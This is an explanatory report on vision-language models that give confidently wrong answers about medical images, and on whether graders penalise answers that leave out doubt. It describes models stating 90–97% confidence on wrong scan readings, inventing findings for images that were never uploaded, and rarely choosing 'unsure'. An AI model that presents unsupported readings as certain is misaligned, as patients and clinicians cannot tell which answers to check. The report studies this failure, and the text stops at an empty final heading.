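# Confident errors by vision-language models on medical images, and whether graders penalise missing expressions of uncertainty

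## Medical image answers and the ways they can show doubt

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work this way when a user uploads a picture, and so do specialist systems such as MedGemma, which Google trained on medical images. The review *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* lists report drafting, question answering, retrieval and triage as tasks these models may support. Patients also use them to ask about a rash or an X-ray.

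A wrong answer is most dangerous when nothing in it suggests that the reader should check it, and VLMs can write such answers as fluently as correct ones. If researchers give wrong answers the same score whether or not they express doubt, developers trying to raise that score have no reason to prefer the ones that do.

### From image to text

*CWCD* (2026), a paper on writing chest X-ray reports by machine, describes the usual design of a vision-language model. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words in numerical form. To handle images, engineers add a vision encoder, which extracts visual features from the image, and then convert those features into the same numerical form as the text tokens. The resulting "visual words" usually come before the user's question. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, predicting each one from the image, the question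 and everything it has written so far. The details vary between models. Gemma-4-12B, one of six models that *Confident but Unreliable* (Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis, 2026) audited on brain MRI scans, has no separate encoder and takes in patches of the image directly.

A model generates "possibly" the same way it generates any other token, so it can omit the word when describing a finding it gets wrong half the time, or include it when describing one it never gets wrong.

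### Three test formats

Medical visual question answering (medical VQA) is the task of answering a question about a medical image, either by choosing an option or by writing free text. Multiple choice is the easiest version to mark. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve VLMs on 1,680 images, each with a question and two to five options. Each model was told to put the letter of its choice in square brackets. Software then read only that letter, so anything else the model wrote, including any doubt, had no effect on its accuracy score.

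Free-text answers have to be read to be graded, because many wordings can be correct. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) give the example of "The cardiac silhouette is enlarged", which is correct where the answer key has only "heart". They used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to compare each response with the image, the question and the key, and it agreed with a human annotator on 96.5% of a sample of free-form answers. It marked responses only right or wrong, so a response could hedge without the mark showing it. *MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests longer free-text answers by having models write the doctor's next reply in 5,620 real consultations from a Chinese online hospital, which include the patients' own images.

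In the full-report format, the model receives a scan and writes the report a radiologist would write. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, had five VLMs report on the chest X-rays of 478 emergency patients, and three chest radiologists rated the reports without knowing who or what had written them. The median length was 5 words for the radiologists' original reports and 275 for MedGemma's. A 275-word report makes many separate claims, and readers cannot tell from a single caution at the end which of them are doubtful.

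### What counts as a confident error

A confident error is a wrong answer given with high stated confidence, or in wording that shows no doubt. When the model states its confidence as a number, researchers can set a cut-off. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 and counted wrong answers at 80 or above as confident errors. That cut-off is a convention, and it excludes a wrong answer at 79. Most answers that patients and doctors read give no number, so the test is whether the wording expresses any doubt about the false claim.

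Hallucination is a different fault from confident error, though the two often occur together. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) defines it as content that is unsupported by the image or contradicts it. That paper covers everyday photographs, but *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies much the same idea to scans. Mickus and colleagues told their annotators to ignore phrases such as "it might be" and judge the underlying claim. "There might be a second dog" is therefore still a hallucination if the picture has no second dog, but it is not a confident error because it is hedged.

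"Hallucination" has no settled meaning in medicine, so published rates are hard to compare. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) applies the word to any output that is clinically coherent but factually incorrect, and includes missed findings. Lim and colleagues use it only for information that nobody could derive from a single frontal chest X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier scan. When one of their models reported a collapsed lung that was not there, they counted this as a false positive, not a hallucination. In this report, the word means content with no basis in the image, however confident the wording.

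Two related cases fall outside the definition. A model can be wrong but mark the doubtful point as doubtful, which is an honest error and often the best anyone could do with a poor image. It can also be right but more certain than its evidence justifies. *JMed48k* (2026) tested 21 models on questions from Japanese licensing exams, with and without the images, and the medical models still answered many of the same questions correctly without them. In tests by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, using a blank image removed 61% of correct answers, so the models could reach roughly four in ten without seeing the patient's scan. Such answers do no immediate harm, but they teach readers to trust a confident tone that has little to do with the image.

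### How an answer can show doubt

Doctors have a large vocabulary of hedges, which are words or phrases that signal doubt about a specific claim, such as "possibly" or "this view cannot exclude a fracture". *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026), a study of written clinical notes without images, splits each hedge into a cue and a target. In "pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded", the cue is "cannot be excluded" and the target is the embolism. The study sorts cues by strength, with "likely" and "suspicious for" above "may represent", while "indeterminate" marks a question the evidence leaves open. The wording matters because a "possible" diagnosis may lead to another scan, whereas a definite one may lead to immediate treatment.

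An answer can also show doubt through a list of alternative diagnoses, which doctors call a differential. A good differential ranks the candidates and gives the findings that favour each. Another way to show doubt is to request missing information, such as a second X-ray from another angle, which tells the reader what evidence is lacking. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of hip X-rays in cerebral palsy, 98% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's responses included a request for further clinical context, which is too many for the requests to single out the doubtful answers.

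A generic disclaimer, such as "I am not a doctor", does not identify which claim is doubtful. Such disclaimers have become rare in some tests. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, showed models mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs, and found a disclaimer in 19.6% of answers from 2023 models and 1.05% of answers from 2025 models. They counted only explicit statements about the model's own limits, not advice to see a doctor. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* also counted referrals, and found some form of caution in 99% of responses to requests for medical advice. Images may also draw fewer cautions than text. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* reports disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers about low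 back pain and in 28% of image answers, although the second figure is based on only 50 responses.

Even when disclaimers appear, they probably do not track the model's uncertainty. Sharma and colleagues found them more often on high-risk images than on low-risk ones. For GPT-4 Turbo, the rate reached 52% on mammograms in the most suspicious category, where the signs of cancer are strongest. This pattern is more consistent with disclaimers reflecting how serious the finding would be than how likely the model is to be wrong.

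A model can instead state a number, such as "80% confident". This is called verbalised confidence, and it is useful only if answers given at 80% are right about 80% of the time. A model can also abstain by declining to answer, saying "I don't know", or passing the case to a human. Models seem to abstain rarely unless prompted. Five of the six models in the brain MRI audit answered every multiple-choice question. When Sabbaghziarani and colleagues added 70 images that were not brain scans, the rate of appropriate abstention ranged from 37% to 75% across models.

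### Confidence that the reader never sees

Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence without asking it. *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) compares two families of methods for doing this with verbalised confidence. The first uses the probabilities the model assigns to its own tokens. In a multiple-choice test, a simple version computes −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the chosen letter. Higher values mean more uncertainty, so the result is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 1.2 when *p* is 0.3.

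The other family of methods asks the same question repeatedly. Fazla and colleagues had each model answer a question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and measured uncertainty as the share of answers that differed from the majority. If eight of the ten answers match, the uncertainty is 0.2. For free text, a variant first groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "no fracture" and "the bones are intact" count as agreement.

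The person who reads a model's answer sees neither how much its answers vary across runs nor the probability it gave each answer. Suppose a model says "no fracture" in six runs and "fracture" in four. The patient sees one of those answers, and its wording may show nothing of the split. These figures can also confirm that a model that sounds certain has little internal doubt. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested the open model Qwen on chest X-rays that did show a pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can make it collapse), and found that it gave the answer "Yes" an average probability of only 0.026. A reader could not tell a bare "No" given at that probability from one given when "Yes" had a probability of 0.45, and both would be confident errors by their wording.

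### Four answers to one knee X-ray

An invented case illustrates the definition. A patient falls, has a knee X-ray and asks a VLM whether anything is broken. The patient has a hairline fracture at the top of the shin bone, which appears on the X-ray only as a faint line. Here are four possible replies.

| Name | Reply | Confident error? |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | "The bones of the knee are intact. There is no fracture." | Yes |
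| Hedged | "The faint line at the top of the shin bone is probably a normal marking, but this view cannot exclude a hairline fracture. A CT scan would settle it." | No |
| Disclaimer | "The bones of the knee are intact. There is no fracture. I am not a doctor and this is not medical advice." | Yes, but a hard case |
| List | "This could be a normal knee, a hairline fracture, a bone bruise, arthritis, a torn ligament, an infection or a tumour." | No, but a hard case |

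The flat and hedged replies are easy to classify. Both favour the wrong reading, but the patient learns from the hedged reply which spot is in doubt, why, and what to do about it.

The disclaimer reply contains the flat reply word for word and remains a confident error, even though reading "I am not a doctor" may lead the patient to see one, who would find the fracture. The model could attach the same sentence to a correct reading of a healthy knee, so it gives the patient no reason to doubt this reading more than any other. Published scoring scales are close to this view but do not match it exactly. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) gives false certainty 1 on a five-point scale, a generic "please consult a doctor" 2, and an answer that names the source of its uncertainty 3. *IMCBench* (2026) remarks alongside its scale for image-based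 conversations that generic disclaimers "do not meaningfully convey this uncertainty".

The list reply is harder still to judge. It includes the fracture among the candidates and asserts no wrong diagnosis, so it cannot be a confident error. Yet it gives a tumour the same weight as the fracture and tells the patient almost nothing new. *Jagged Judges* (2026), which deals with written arguments outside medicine, has a five-step hedging scale whose last step is hedging so heavy that a clear position is difficult to discern. Real models give such replies. Lim and colleagues describe a 26-year-old with a large pneumothorax whose lung had obviously collapsed under the pressure. MedGemma listed mass, infection, fluid or consolidation as explanations for the collapsed tissue. Its reports had about the same rate of clinically significant disagreements as the radiologists' own (27.9% against 30.3%),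 but its language was rated the least clear of all, partly because one rater consistently marked down the long lists.

The list reply would become a confident error if it were changed slightly to "This is either arthritis or a bone bruise." That wording seems to leave the diagnosis open, but it rules out the fracture without expressing any doubt.

### Rubrics and graders

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria or rated dimensions used to score an answer. A grader is the person or model that applies a rubric or an answer key, and an LLM grader is a large language model (LLM) that does this. Zhou and colleagues built a separate rubric for each of their consultations. A language model drafted the criteria, with positive weights for desirable content such as a correct differential and negative weights for hallucinations, contradictions and unsafe advice. Physicians sent the draft back with corrections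 until they had none left, and an LLM grader then applied the approved version to the models' replies. Jiang and colleagues instead propose one general rubric with seven domains, including the handling of uncertainty. They wrote it for text records, and nobody has yet tested whether two raters using it would agree.

Graders can penalise missing doubt only if the rubric has a criterion for it. In the knee X-ray example, if the only criterion is "identifies the fracture", the flat, hedged and disclaimer replies all fail, the list reply may well pass, and even a careful grader cannot reward the hedge. If the rubric also has a criterion such as "states that this view cannot exclude a fracture", the grader must notice that the flat reply lacks any such statement, and must not accept "this is not medical advice" in its place.

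## How often models are confidently wrong about medical images

Researchers have measured how often VLMs are confidently wrong on particular sets of medical images, but nobody has measured it in everyday use. The results depend heavily on which images the researchers chose and how they asked the question. The most direct figures come from brain scans, where researchers asked models to state their confidence as a number. ClinEdge and Radiology's Last Exam, two tests built from difficult cases, cover the chatbots that patients and doctors use, but neither includes confidence figures.

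### Stated confidence on brain scans

Sabbaghziarani and colleagues' August 2026 audit used 4,032 brain MRI slices (single flat images from a three-dimensional scan) from 150 patients treated for glioma, a kind of brain tumour, and 100 healthy volunteers. Six open models, each with 3 to 12 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions about the type of MRI scan, the plane of the slice, whether it showed a brain, whether it showed a tumour, and which side any tumour was on. The answer key came from scan records and existing tumour outlines drawn by experts.

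| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence when wrong (0–100) | Confident errors, share of all answers | Confident errors, share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.0% | 97 | 33.0% | about 100% |
| MedGemma-4B | 57.1% | 95 | 42.8% | about 100% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 56.7% | 92 | 42.6% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.3% | 82 | 36.0% | 82% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53.1% | 92 | 46.2% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 51.4% | 84 | 35.7% | 73% |

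Depending on the model, between a third and nearly half of all answers were wrong and had a stated confidence of 80 or more. The last column divides that rate by the model's error rate to give the share of wrong answers with a confidence of 80 or more. This share is close to 100% for four of the six models. Only the two Qwen models stated a confidence below 80 for a noticeable share of their wrong answers.

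Gemma-4-12B was the most accurate model and also the most confident when wrong. It still had the lowest rate of confident errors because it made fewer errors overall. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy does not necessarily bring safer confidence. They do not claim that better models are more overconfident, which six models are too few to establish. MedGemma-4B, the medical version of Gemma-3-4B, was better than the original at detecting tumours but also more confident when wrong, with an average confidence of 95 compared with 92.

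The 33–46% range pools all five questions, so it is not a rate of confidently wrong tumour diagnoses. Naming the wrong plane adds as much to it as missing a tumour. All six models were close to guessing on which side the tumour lay, which also raises the total.

In *Answer or Defer?*, a follow-up study from November, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked models only whether a slice showed a tumour or another gross abnormality. They gave 3,888 of the slices to the same six models and to two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. MedGemma-4B missed the abnormality in 58% of the slices that had one, with an average confidence of 95. Gemma-3-4B reported an abnormality on 73% of the healthy volunteers' slices, with an average confidence just under 90. On a typical slice with a lesion, fewer than four of the eight models gave the right answer.

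The models' stated confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. When Gemma-4-12B answered "yes", its confidence averaged 97 whether or not there was a lesion, and when it answered "no", its confidence averaged about 90 in both cases. Confidence also varied little with lesion size. Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model, detected the largest lesions nearly twice as often as the smallest, but its average confidence rose only from 95 to 96.

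A hospital might hope to act on a model's most confident answers and send the rest to a radiologist. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tried every possible confidence cut-off on the glioma patients' slices, and no cut-off brought any model's error rate down to 5%. They chose the cut-offs after seeing the results, which should have made the target easier to reach. When they allowed 10% errors, Gemma-4-12B could keep about a quarter of the slices, and no other model could keep more than 2.5%.

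Some of these errors may come from the answer key. The expert outlines include surgical cavities and treatment-related changes, and the experts drew them using several types of scan, whereas the model saw only one. A slice can therefore count as abnormal even when the abnormality is invisible on it. To check this, Sabbaghziarani and colleagues repeated the search for four models on large lesions and on slices well away from any outline. They still could not reach the 5% target, so a faulty key is unlikely to be the main explanation, although no radiologist has reread the slices.

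The cut-off of 80 also excludes some serious failures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B found only 4% of the slices with a lesion, and its average confidence on the tumour question was around 70, so many of its misses probably fall below the cut-off and would not count as confident errors. On the glioma patients' slices, its "no" answers were wrong about 69% of the time, so a confidence of 70 was far too high.

These studies are good evidence that, for small open models reading single slices, the stated confidence percentage is a poor warning of error. They are weaker evidence about the wording patients would read, because few people ask a chatbot for a percentage. The August audit also asked its questions in open-ended form. When the image didn't support an abnormality, the models still asserted one in 3% to 13% of cases, not counting expressions of uncertainty. That range is far below 33–46%, but it leaves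 out missed tumours, wrong planes and every other kind of mistake, so it isn't evidence that free text is safer.

### ClinEdge and the missing doubt

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven systems through their public interfaces, at the highest reasoning setting each one offered: ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Fable 5, Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek Vision, Sarvam 105B and Perplexity Sonar 2. Each system received 32 cases from real patients, most of them orthopaedic. Thirty cases came with X-rays, CT or MRI scans, one came with a clinical photograph, and one had no image. The system chose from a list of options in 11 cases and wrote a free answer in the other 21. Six scenarios appeared in both formats, so the cases cover 26 different scenarios.

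An orthopaedic surgeon compared each answer with what had happened to the patient. An open-ended answer passed if acting on it would have been acceptable care. To pass a multiple-choice question, a system had to pick the right option and read the image correctly. In one case all seven systems picked the right option, but three failed because they misread the image. A panel of nineteen physicians then reviewed every case and every grade.

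Of the 224 answers, 47 passed (21.0%, 95% confidence interval 16% to 27%). The best systems passed 8 cases and the worst passed 5, a difference too small to rank the systems. Four of the 224 answers were Perplexity runs that failed to complete for technical reasons, but excluding them only raises the pass rate to 21.4%. All seven systems failed the same eleven cases.

The systems also tended to make the same mistakes. In nine of the eleven multiple-choice cases, more than half of them picked the same wrong answer, and all seven missed the second fracture on a hip X-ray. A patient who checks a confident answer with a second chatbot may well get the same wrong answer and trust it more.

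In other cases, disagreement between systems revealed uncertainty that no single answer would have shown. All seven systems failed the case of a 73-year-old woman who had knee pain after a fall, three years after a knee replacement. Most of them diagnosed a fracture around the implant, but some put it in the thigh bone and others in the shin bone, from the same X-ray. ChatGPT also gave a different diagnosis on an earlier date than on the day of grading.

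Sharma and colleagues claim that whenever a system failed a case, it had not expressed uncertainty, requested a better image or refused to answer. If this is right, it applies to all 173 failed answers.

This observation may be unreliable. It comes from the grading log, where the surgeon noted the specific error behind each failure. Sharma and colleagues do not define what would count as being unsure or report whether two readers agreed on it. The rubric has no item for uncertainty, so a phrase such as "probably" or "if the CT confirms this" could easily have gone unrecorded.

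The paper also contains a near-counterexample. On a pelvic fracture case, DeepSeek Vision stated that the 3D CT scan had not been uploaded, although it had been. It then chose the wrong operation and failed. This was arguably a technical fault rather than an expression of doubt, and the system did not ask for a better image. But a reader would learn from the statement that the system answered without the CT scan, which is the kind of warning that Sharma and colleagues say was absent.

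A count of zero is also surprising because, in the earlier study of hip X-rays in cerebral palsy, nearly every response from an older Gemini model included a request for more clinical context. Newer models may well hedge less, and the questions were different, but a drop from nearly all to none needs a careful count to support it.

Even a perfect count would leave out the 47 answers that passed. If those were equally free of doubt, patients could not have used tone to tell right answers from wrong ones. If they contained more hedges, the systems would have expressed doubt mainly when they were right. The grading notes contain a hint of the second possibility. Sharma and colleagues explain that a system could pass a free-response case by describing every reasonable option, and that multiple choice then exposed the hedging. In one case of a worn cervical spine, all seven systems passed in free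 text, but only one passed in multiple choice.

The evidence shows only that the experts who read the failed answers found them fluent and confident, and noticed no doubt they thought worth recording. That is still worrying, because a patient would probably notice no more doubt than the experts did. Another team could settle the question by going back to the saved conversations and coding all the answers, passed and failed, for hedges tied to specific claims.

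The 21% figure applies more narrowly because ClinEdge included only cases with a feature that the clinicians expected to mislead a model, such as a hidden second injury or a history that contradicts the image. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading the failure rates as everyday error rates. They did not give the cases to other doctors, so the study cannot show how many a competent physician would have got wrong. They may also sell evaluations on the 28 cases they kept private, which gives them a financial interest in current systems failing the test.

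### Radiology's Last Exam

An earlier test, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), compared AI models with doctors on 50 difficult "spot diagnosis" cases, in which a radiologist should be able to name the disease from the image alone. Two experienced radiologists picked the cases and left out any with a broad range of possible diagnoses. Four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five AI models each gave a single diagnosis per case. An exact match earned one point and a partly correct answer half a point.

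The radiologists scored 83% and the trainees 45%. GPT-5 was the best model at 30%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 29%, OpenAI's o3 at 23%, Grok-4 at 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 at 1%. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high improved its score only from 25% to 26%, and each answer took six times as long.

These scores show how often the models were wrong, but not whether they would have hedged if allowed to. The researchers instructed every model, "Do not provide any description, explanation, uncertainty statements, or additional text." Each wrong diagnosis therefore appeared as a bare disease name, which makes it a confident error by wording, but the researchers had required that wording. The scores are sometimes quoted as evidence that chatbots are overconfident, but this test can't show that.

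Two months later, the best score had risen sharply. On 20 November 2025, the same team published *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), which used the same 50 cases and prompt. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% in the web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through Google's programming interface.

The model's lead over the trainees is less certain than the title suggests. The original paper reports that the trainees scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays. Those figures imply an overall score of about 56%, not 45%, and the paper does not explain the difference. If 56% is correct, the model would have been behind the trainees in the web interface and about level with them in the other runs. The radiologists are well ahead whichever figure is correct.

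The November update also shows how easily evaluators treat doubt as a defect. It compares the two models on a case of appendicitis. GPT-5's reasoning wavered between two kinds of bowel obstruction and Crohn's disease before settling on a wrong answer, and Datta and colleagues list this hesitation among its faults. They praise Gemini 3.0 Pro for concluding "decisively" with the right diagnosis. Gemini's answer was clearly better, but GPT-5's hesitation was an appropriate response to a scan it could not read. The main problem was the prompt, which allowed only a one-line diagnosis, so the reader could not see any of that hesitation.

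### Kinds of error

Datta and colleagues also read the models' reasoning and sorted the mistakes into types. Their examples come from GPT-5.

| Type of error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Under-detection | The model misses a visible abnormality | It missed a ballooning at the lower end of a ureter |
| Over-detection | The model confidently reports something that is not there | In the same patient, it reported cysts in two normal kidneys |
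| Mislocalisation | The model puts a real abnormality in the wrong place | It saw a cyst in the chest but did not place it in the heart |
| Misinterpretation | The model sees the abnormality but draws the wrong conclusion | It noticed a raised collarbone but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder joint |
| Premature closure | The model settles on a diagnosis without weighing others | It diagnosed the wrong brain disorder from one affected region |
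| Findings–summary discordance | The conclusion contradicts the model's own description | It described over-inflated lungs and then called the X-ray normal |

Datta and colleagues classify the first three as perceptual errors, the next two as interpretive errors, and the last as a communication error. They add four biases that can contribute to any of these errors: anchoring on an early guess, favouring diagnoses that are common in training data, overlooking part of the image, and being influenced by the form of the question. In an example of the fourth bias, GPT-5 identified two abnormal joins between the bones of a foot but named only one in its answer, probably because the prompt asked for a single diagnosis.

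The list has no category for missing expressions of doubt, but it helps show where they could have been useful. A model that misinterprets a raised collarbone has detected the abnormality and could have offered a second explanation. If it overlooks a fracture, however, it has no suspicious finding to hedge about and could at most state the limits of the image. Datta and colleagues regard missed abnormalities as particularly common, although they give no counts by type. If they are right, many confident errors are of the type that is hardest to hedge.

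Their results also don't show whether people would have been better at knowing when they were wrong, since the radiologists and trainees did not state their confidence either. Human readers can be overconfident too, especially on cases chosen to be hard. גואטה (2026), in *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* ("80% confidence, only 37% success"), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, describes a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and the Rambam medical centre. The professionals in the study diagnosed difficult X-rays correctly only about 37% of the time, while their confidence stayed very high.

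### Newer models and rising accuracy

In October 2026, Lynch (2026), in *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, tested two more recent models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 200 skin lesions. Laboratory examination of tissue had confirmed each lesion's diagnosis. The models received two photographs of each lesion, one taken through a dermatologist's magnifying lens. They had to choose among six diagnoses or answer "unsure", and state their confidence.

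GPT-6 Astra correctly diagnosed 84 lesions and Claude Fable 5.1 85, or about 42% each. A small image classifier based on a 2015 design and trained on skin images got 125 right, so the photographs contained more information than the two chatbots used. GPT-6 Astra recognised only 8 of the 30 melanomas and Claude Fable 5.1 only 11. GPT-6 Astra called one melanoma a basal cell carcinoma, a less dangerous skin cancer, with 95% confidence. Both chatbots mistook another melanoma, on a patient's ear, for a harmless warty growth and advised that the patient could be discharged.

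As in ClinEdge, the cases were harder than average, because a clinician had been worried enough to have even the harmless moles biopsied. The test was one dermatologist's own and used one prompt, and a single wrong answer at 95% confidence does not establish how often models are confidently wrong. It does show that a current model can be nearly certain and wrong about a dangerous lesion even when the prompt explicitly offers "unsure" as an answer.

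The models and images in these studies differ too much for anyone to infer a trend from the results. The rate of confident error is the share of answers that are wrong multiplied by the share of those wrong answers that sound certain. Better image reading lowers the first share but does not necessarily change the second.

In the brain MRI audit, Gemma-4-12B gave about 16 percentage points fewer wrong answers than Qwen2.5-VL-3B but only about 3 points fewer confident errors, because it gave practically all of its wrong answers with high confidence, compared with 73% for the Qwen model. Counting confidence can also change which model ranks first. When Radiology's Last Exam began to count confidence in its second version, Claude Fable 5 came first although Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when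 they're wrong*.

As models become more accurate, a confident tone becomes less misleading on average. A model that always states 97% confidence would be calibrated overall if it were right 97% of the time. Patients would still have no way to tell which three answers in a hundred to doubt, and the models tested so far are far less accurate than that on difficult images.

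## Why a wrong reading can sound certain

In a confident error, the wrong reading and the missing doubt can have different causes. A model may get the reading wrong because it hardly used the image, and sound certain because its wording is only weakly related to how likely the answer is to be right. The experiments on how models state confidence used only text, so applying their results to medical images is an assumption.

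### Answers that hardly depend on the image

A language prior is a model's tendency to give a particular answer because of the words in the question. Hands with five fingers are far more common in training data than hands with six, so "five" is the likely answer to "How many fingers does this hand have?" even before the model uses the image. That answer is correct for most patients, but not for those with an unusual number of fingers.

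In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) tested 25 VLMs on 100 images of unusual anatomy and 100 matched images of typical anatomy. The models' average accuracy fell from 71% on the typical images to 28% on the unusual ones. Three medical students averaged 83% on the unusual images. When a patient's kidneys had fused into one, the models answered "two" in 96% of cases. Leading models rarely chose "Unsure" when it was offered, and did so no more often on the unusual images (2.5%) than on the typical ones (3.1%). When the researchers reversed the expectation in the prompt, the accuracy gap reversed too, which is good evidence that the models' prior expectation of typical anatomy causes many of these errors. Poor perception may also contribute, because a model that cannot make out the kidneys has little except that expectation on which to base its answer.

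Another way to test for priors is to remove the image. Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, asked four open VLMs to rate breast density in mammograms and score them on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting suspicious findings. Each model gave an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 for every option, and a one-sentence explanation. The researchers then replaced the mammogram with an unrelated photograph or a blank grey image, or left it out, so that the correct answer was "None of the above".

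| Model | BI-RADS: "None of the above", real mammogram | BI-RADS: same, no valid image | Density: same, real mammogram | Density: same, no valid image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.7% |
| Lingshu-7B | 0.0% | 20.6% | 0.0% | 20.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 62.8% | 91.7% | 33.2% | 81.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 13.7% | 91.0% | 0.0% | 75.3% |

MedGemma gave a BI-RADS category every time, with a confidence of about 95, even when the image showed no breast. Qwen's rejection of such images is weak evidence that it is safer, because it also rejected most of the real mammograms on the BI-RADS question. Confidence in the chosen answer generally stayed near 90–100 whatever the image, so a reader could not have used it to tell that the mammogram was missing.

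Larger commercial models can even describe images they were never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and related models 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without supplying any images. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. For most of them, the rate rose to 90–100% when the researchers added instructions that are common in benchmark tests. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. It reported diseases more often than normal findings, and melanoma and a severe type of heart attack were among its most common diagnoses, so a user whose photograph fails to upload could still receive a cancer diagnosis.

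The questions may cause part of this effect, because each one presupposes that an image exists. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. They take this as a sign that the model works differently when a prompt implies an image. The model could also be accepting the user's premise, which would be a fault in conversation more than in vision. Either way, their definition counts only descriptions given without any expression of uncertainty, so the result covers both the baseless reading and the missing doubt.

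Some newer models handle a missing image better. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-4-26B declined every question about a finding when it received no X-ray. When it was shown a photograph of a cat, it usually replied, "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".

A model that detects a missing image may still make little use of a real one. Lotfinia and colleagues tested this by keeping each question fixed and swapping in another patient's X-ray. Of the five VLMs they tested, LLaVA-Med-7B answered "Yes" to everything, and Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it reversed. The other three did use the image, but when the new X-ray reversed the correct answer, they still repeated about half of the answers they had got right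 on the first X-ray. A language model that received only the question text scored 55.3% overall, higher than two of the VLMs. It scored 91.8% on a set of questions where the finding was always present, because it nearly always answered "Yes".

Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the area of the X-ray that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. Correct answers that changed when this area was covered had slightly lower confidence than those that stayed the same, for example 82% against 94% for Qwen3-VL-32B, measured as the probability the model assigned to its answer. They should have had higher confidence if confidence reflected visual evidence. However, the comparison is biased, because an answer that was already borderline changes more easily. An unchanged answer also does not prove that a model ignored the image, since the rest of an X-ray often contains clues. One radiologist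 kept 87% of her correct answers with the marked area covered.

### Images that the model cannot tell apart

A model can also fail because its vision encoder turns two different images into nearly the same numbers. In *MediConfusion*, Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues (2025) searched a radiology collection for such pairs. They kept pairs with a similarity score of at least 0.9 from a medical encoder but at most 0.75 from a general vision model. GPT-4 then wrote a two-option question for each pair, with a different correct answer for each image. A radiologist checked and revised the 352 resulting items.

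A model earned credit for a pair only if it got both images right, which random guessing achieves 25% of the time. A model that ignores the images gives the same answer twice and scores zero. GPT-4o scored 18.8% and OpenAI's o1 scored 21.6%. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 29.5%, slightly above chance, although the abstract states that all models fell below it. GPT-4o gave the same answer to both images in 75% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

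These models are now old, and the researchers chose the pairs to be confusing, so the scores do not show how often such confusion happens in practice. It is also impossible to tell from the scores whether a weak encoder or a strong language prior is responsible, since either leads a model to give the same answer for both images. RadFM, a medical model with a different type of encoder, also did badly, which suggests that the problem is not limited to one encoder design.

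*Medical-Checklist* (Limanond, Suganuma and Okatani, 2026) provides evidence that language priors are only part of the explanation. The researchers gave four medical models an image with two captions, one correct and one with a single medical term swapped for a random term of the same category, such as "Arteriography of the chest" instead of "Plain x-ray of the chest". Across 65,464 such tests, none of the models distinguished between the captions as reliably as the researchers expected.

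Most of the altered captions were medical nonsense, so a model that knew medical language well could often have rejected them without looking at the image. The failures therefore suggest weak links between medical terms and images, rather than a prior that overrides good vision. The four models are older designs, and only LLaVA-Med writes answers in sentences.

Vision failures like these can explain why a model misreads an image, but they do not by themselves force it to sound certain. A developer could still train a model with a weak encoder to hedge on the kinds of question it often gets wrong.

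### Errors that repeat

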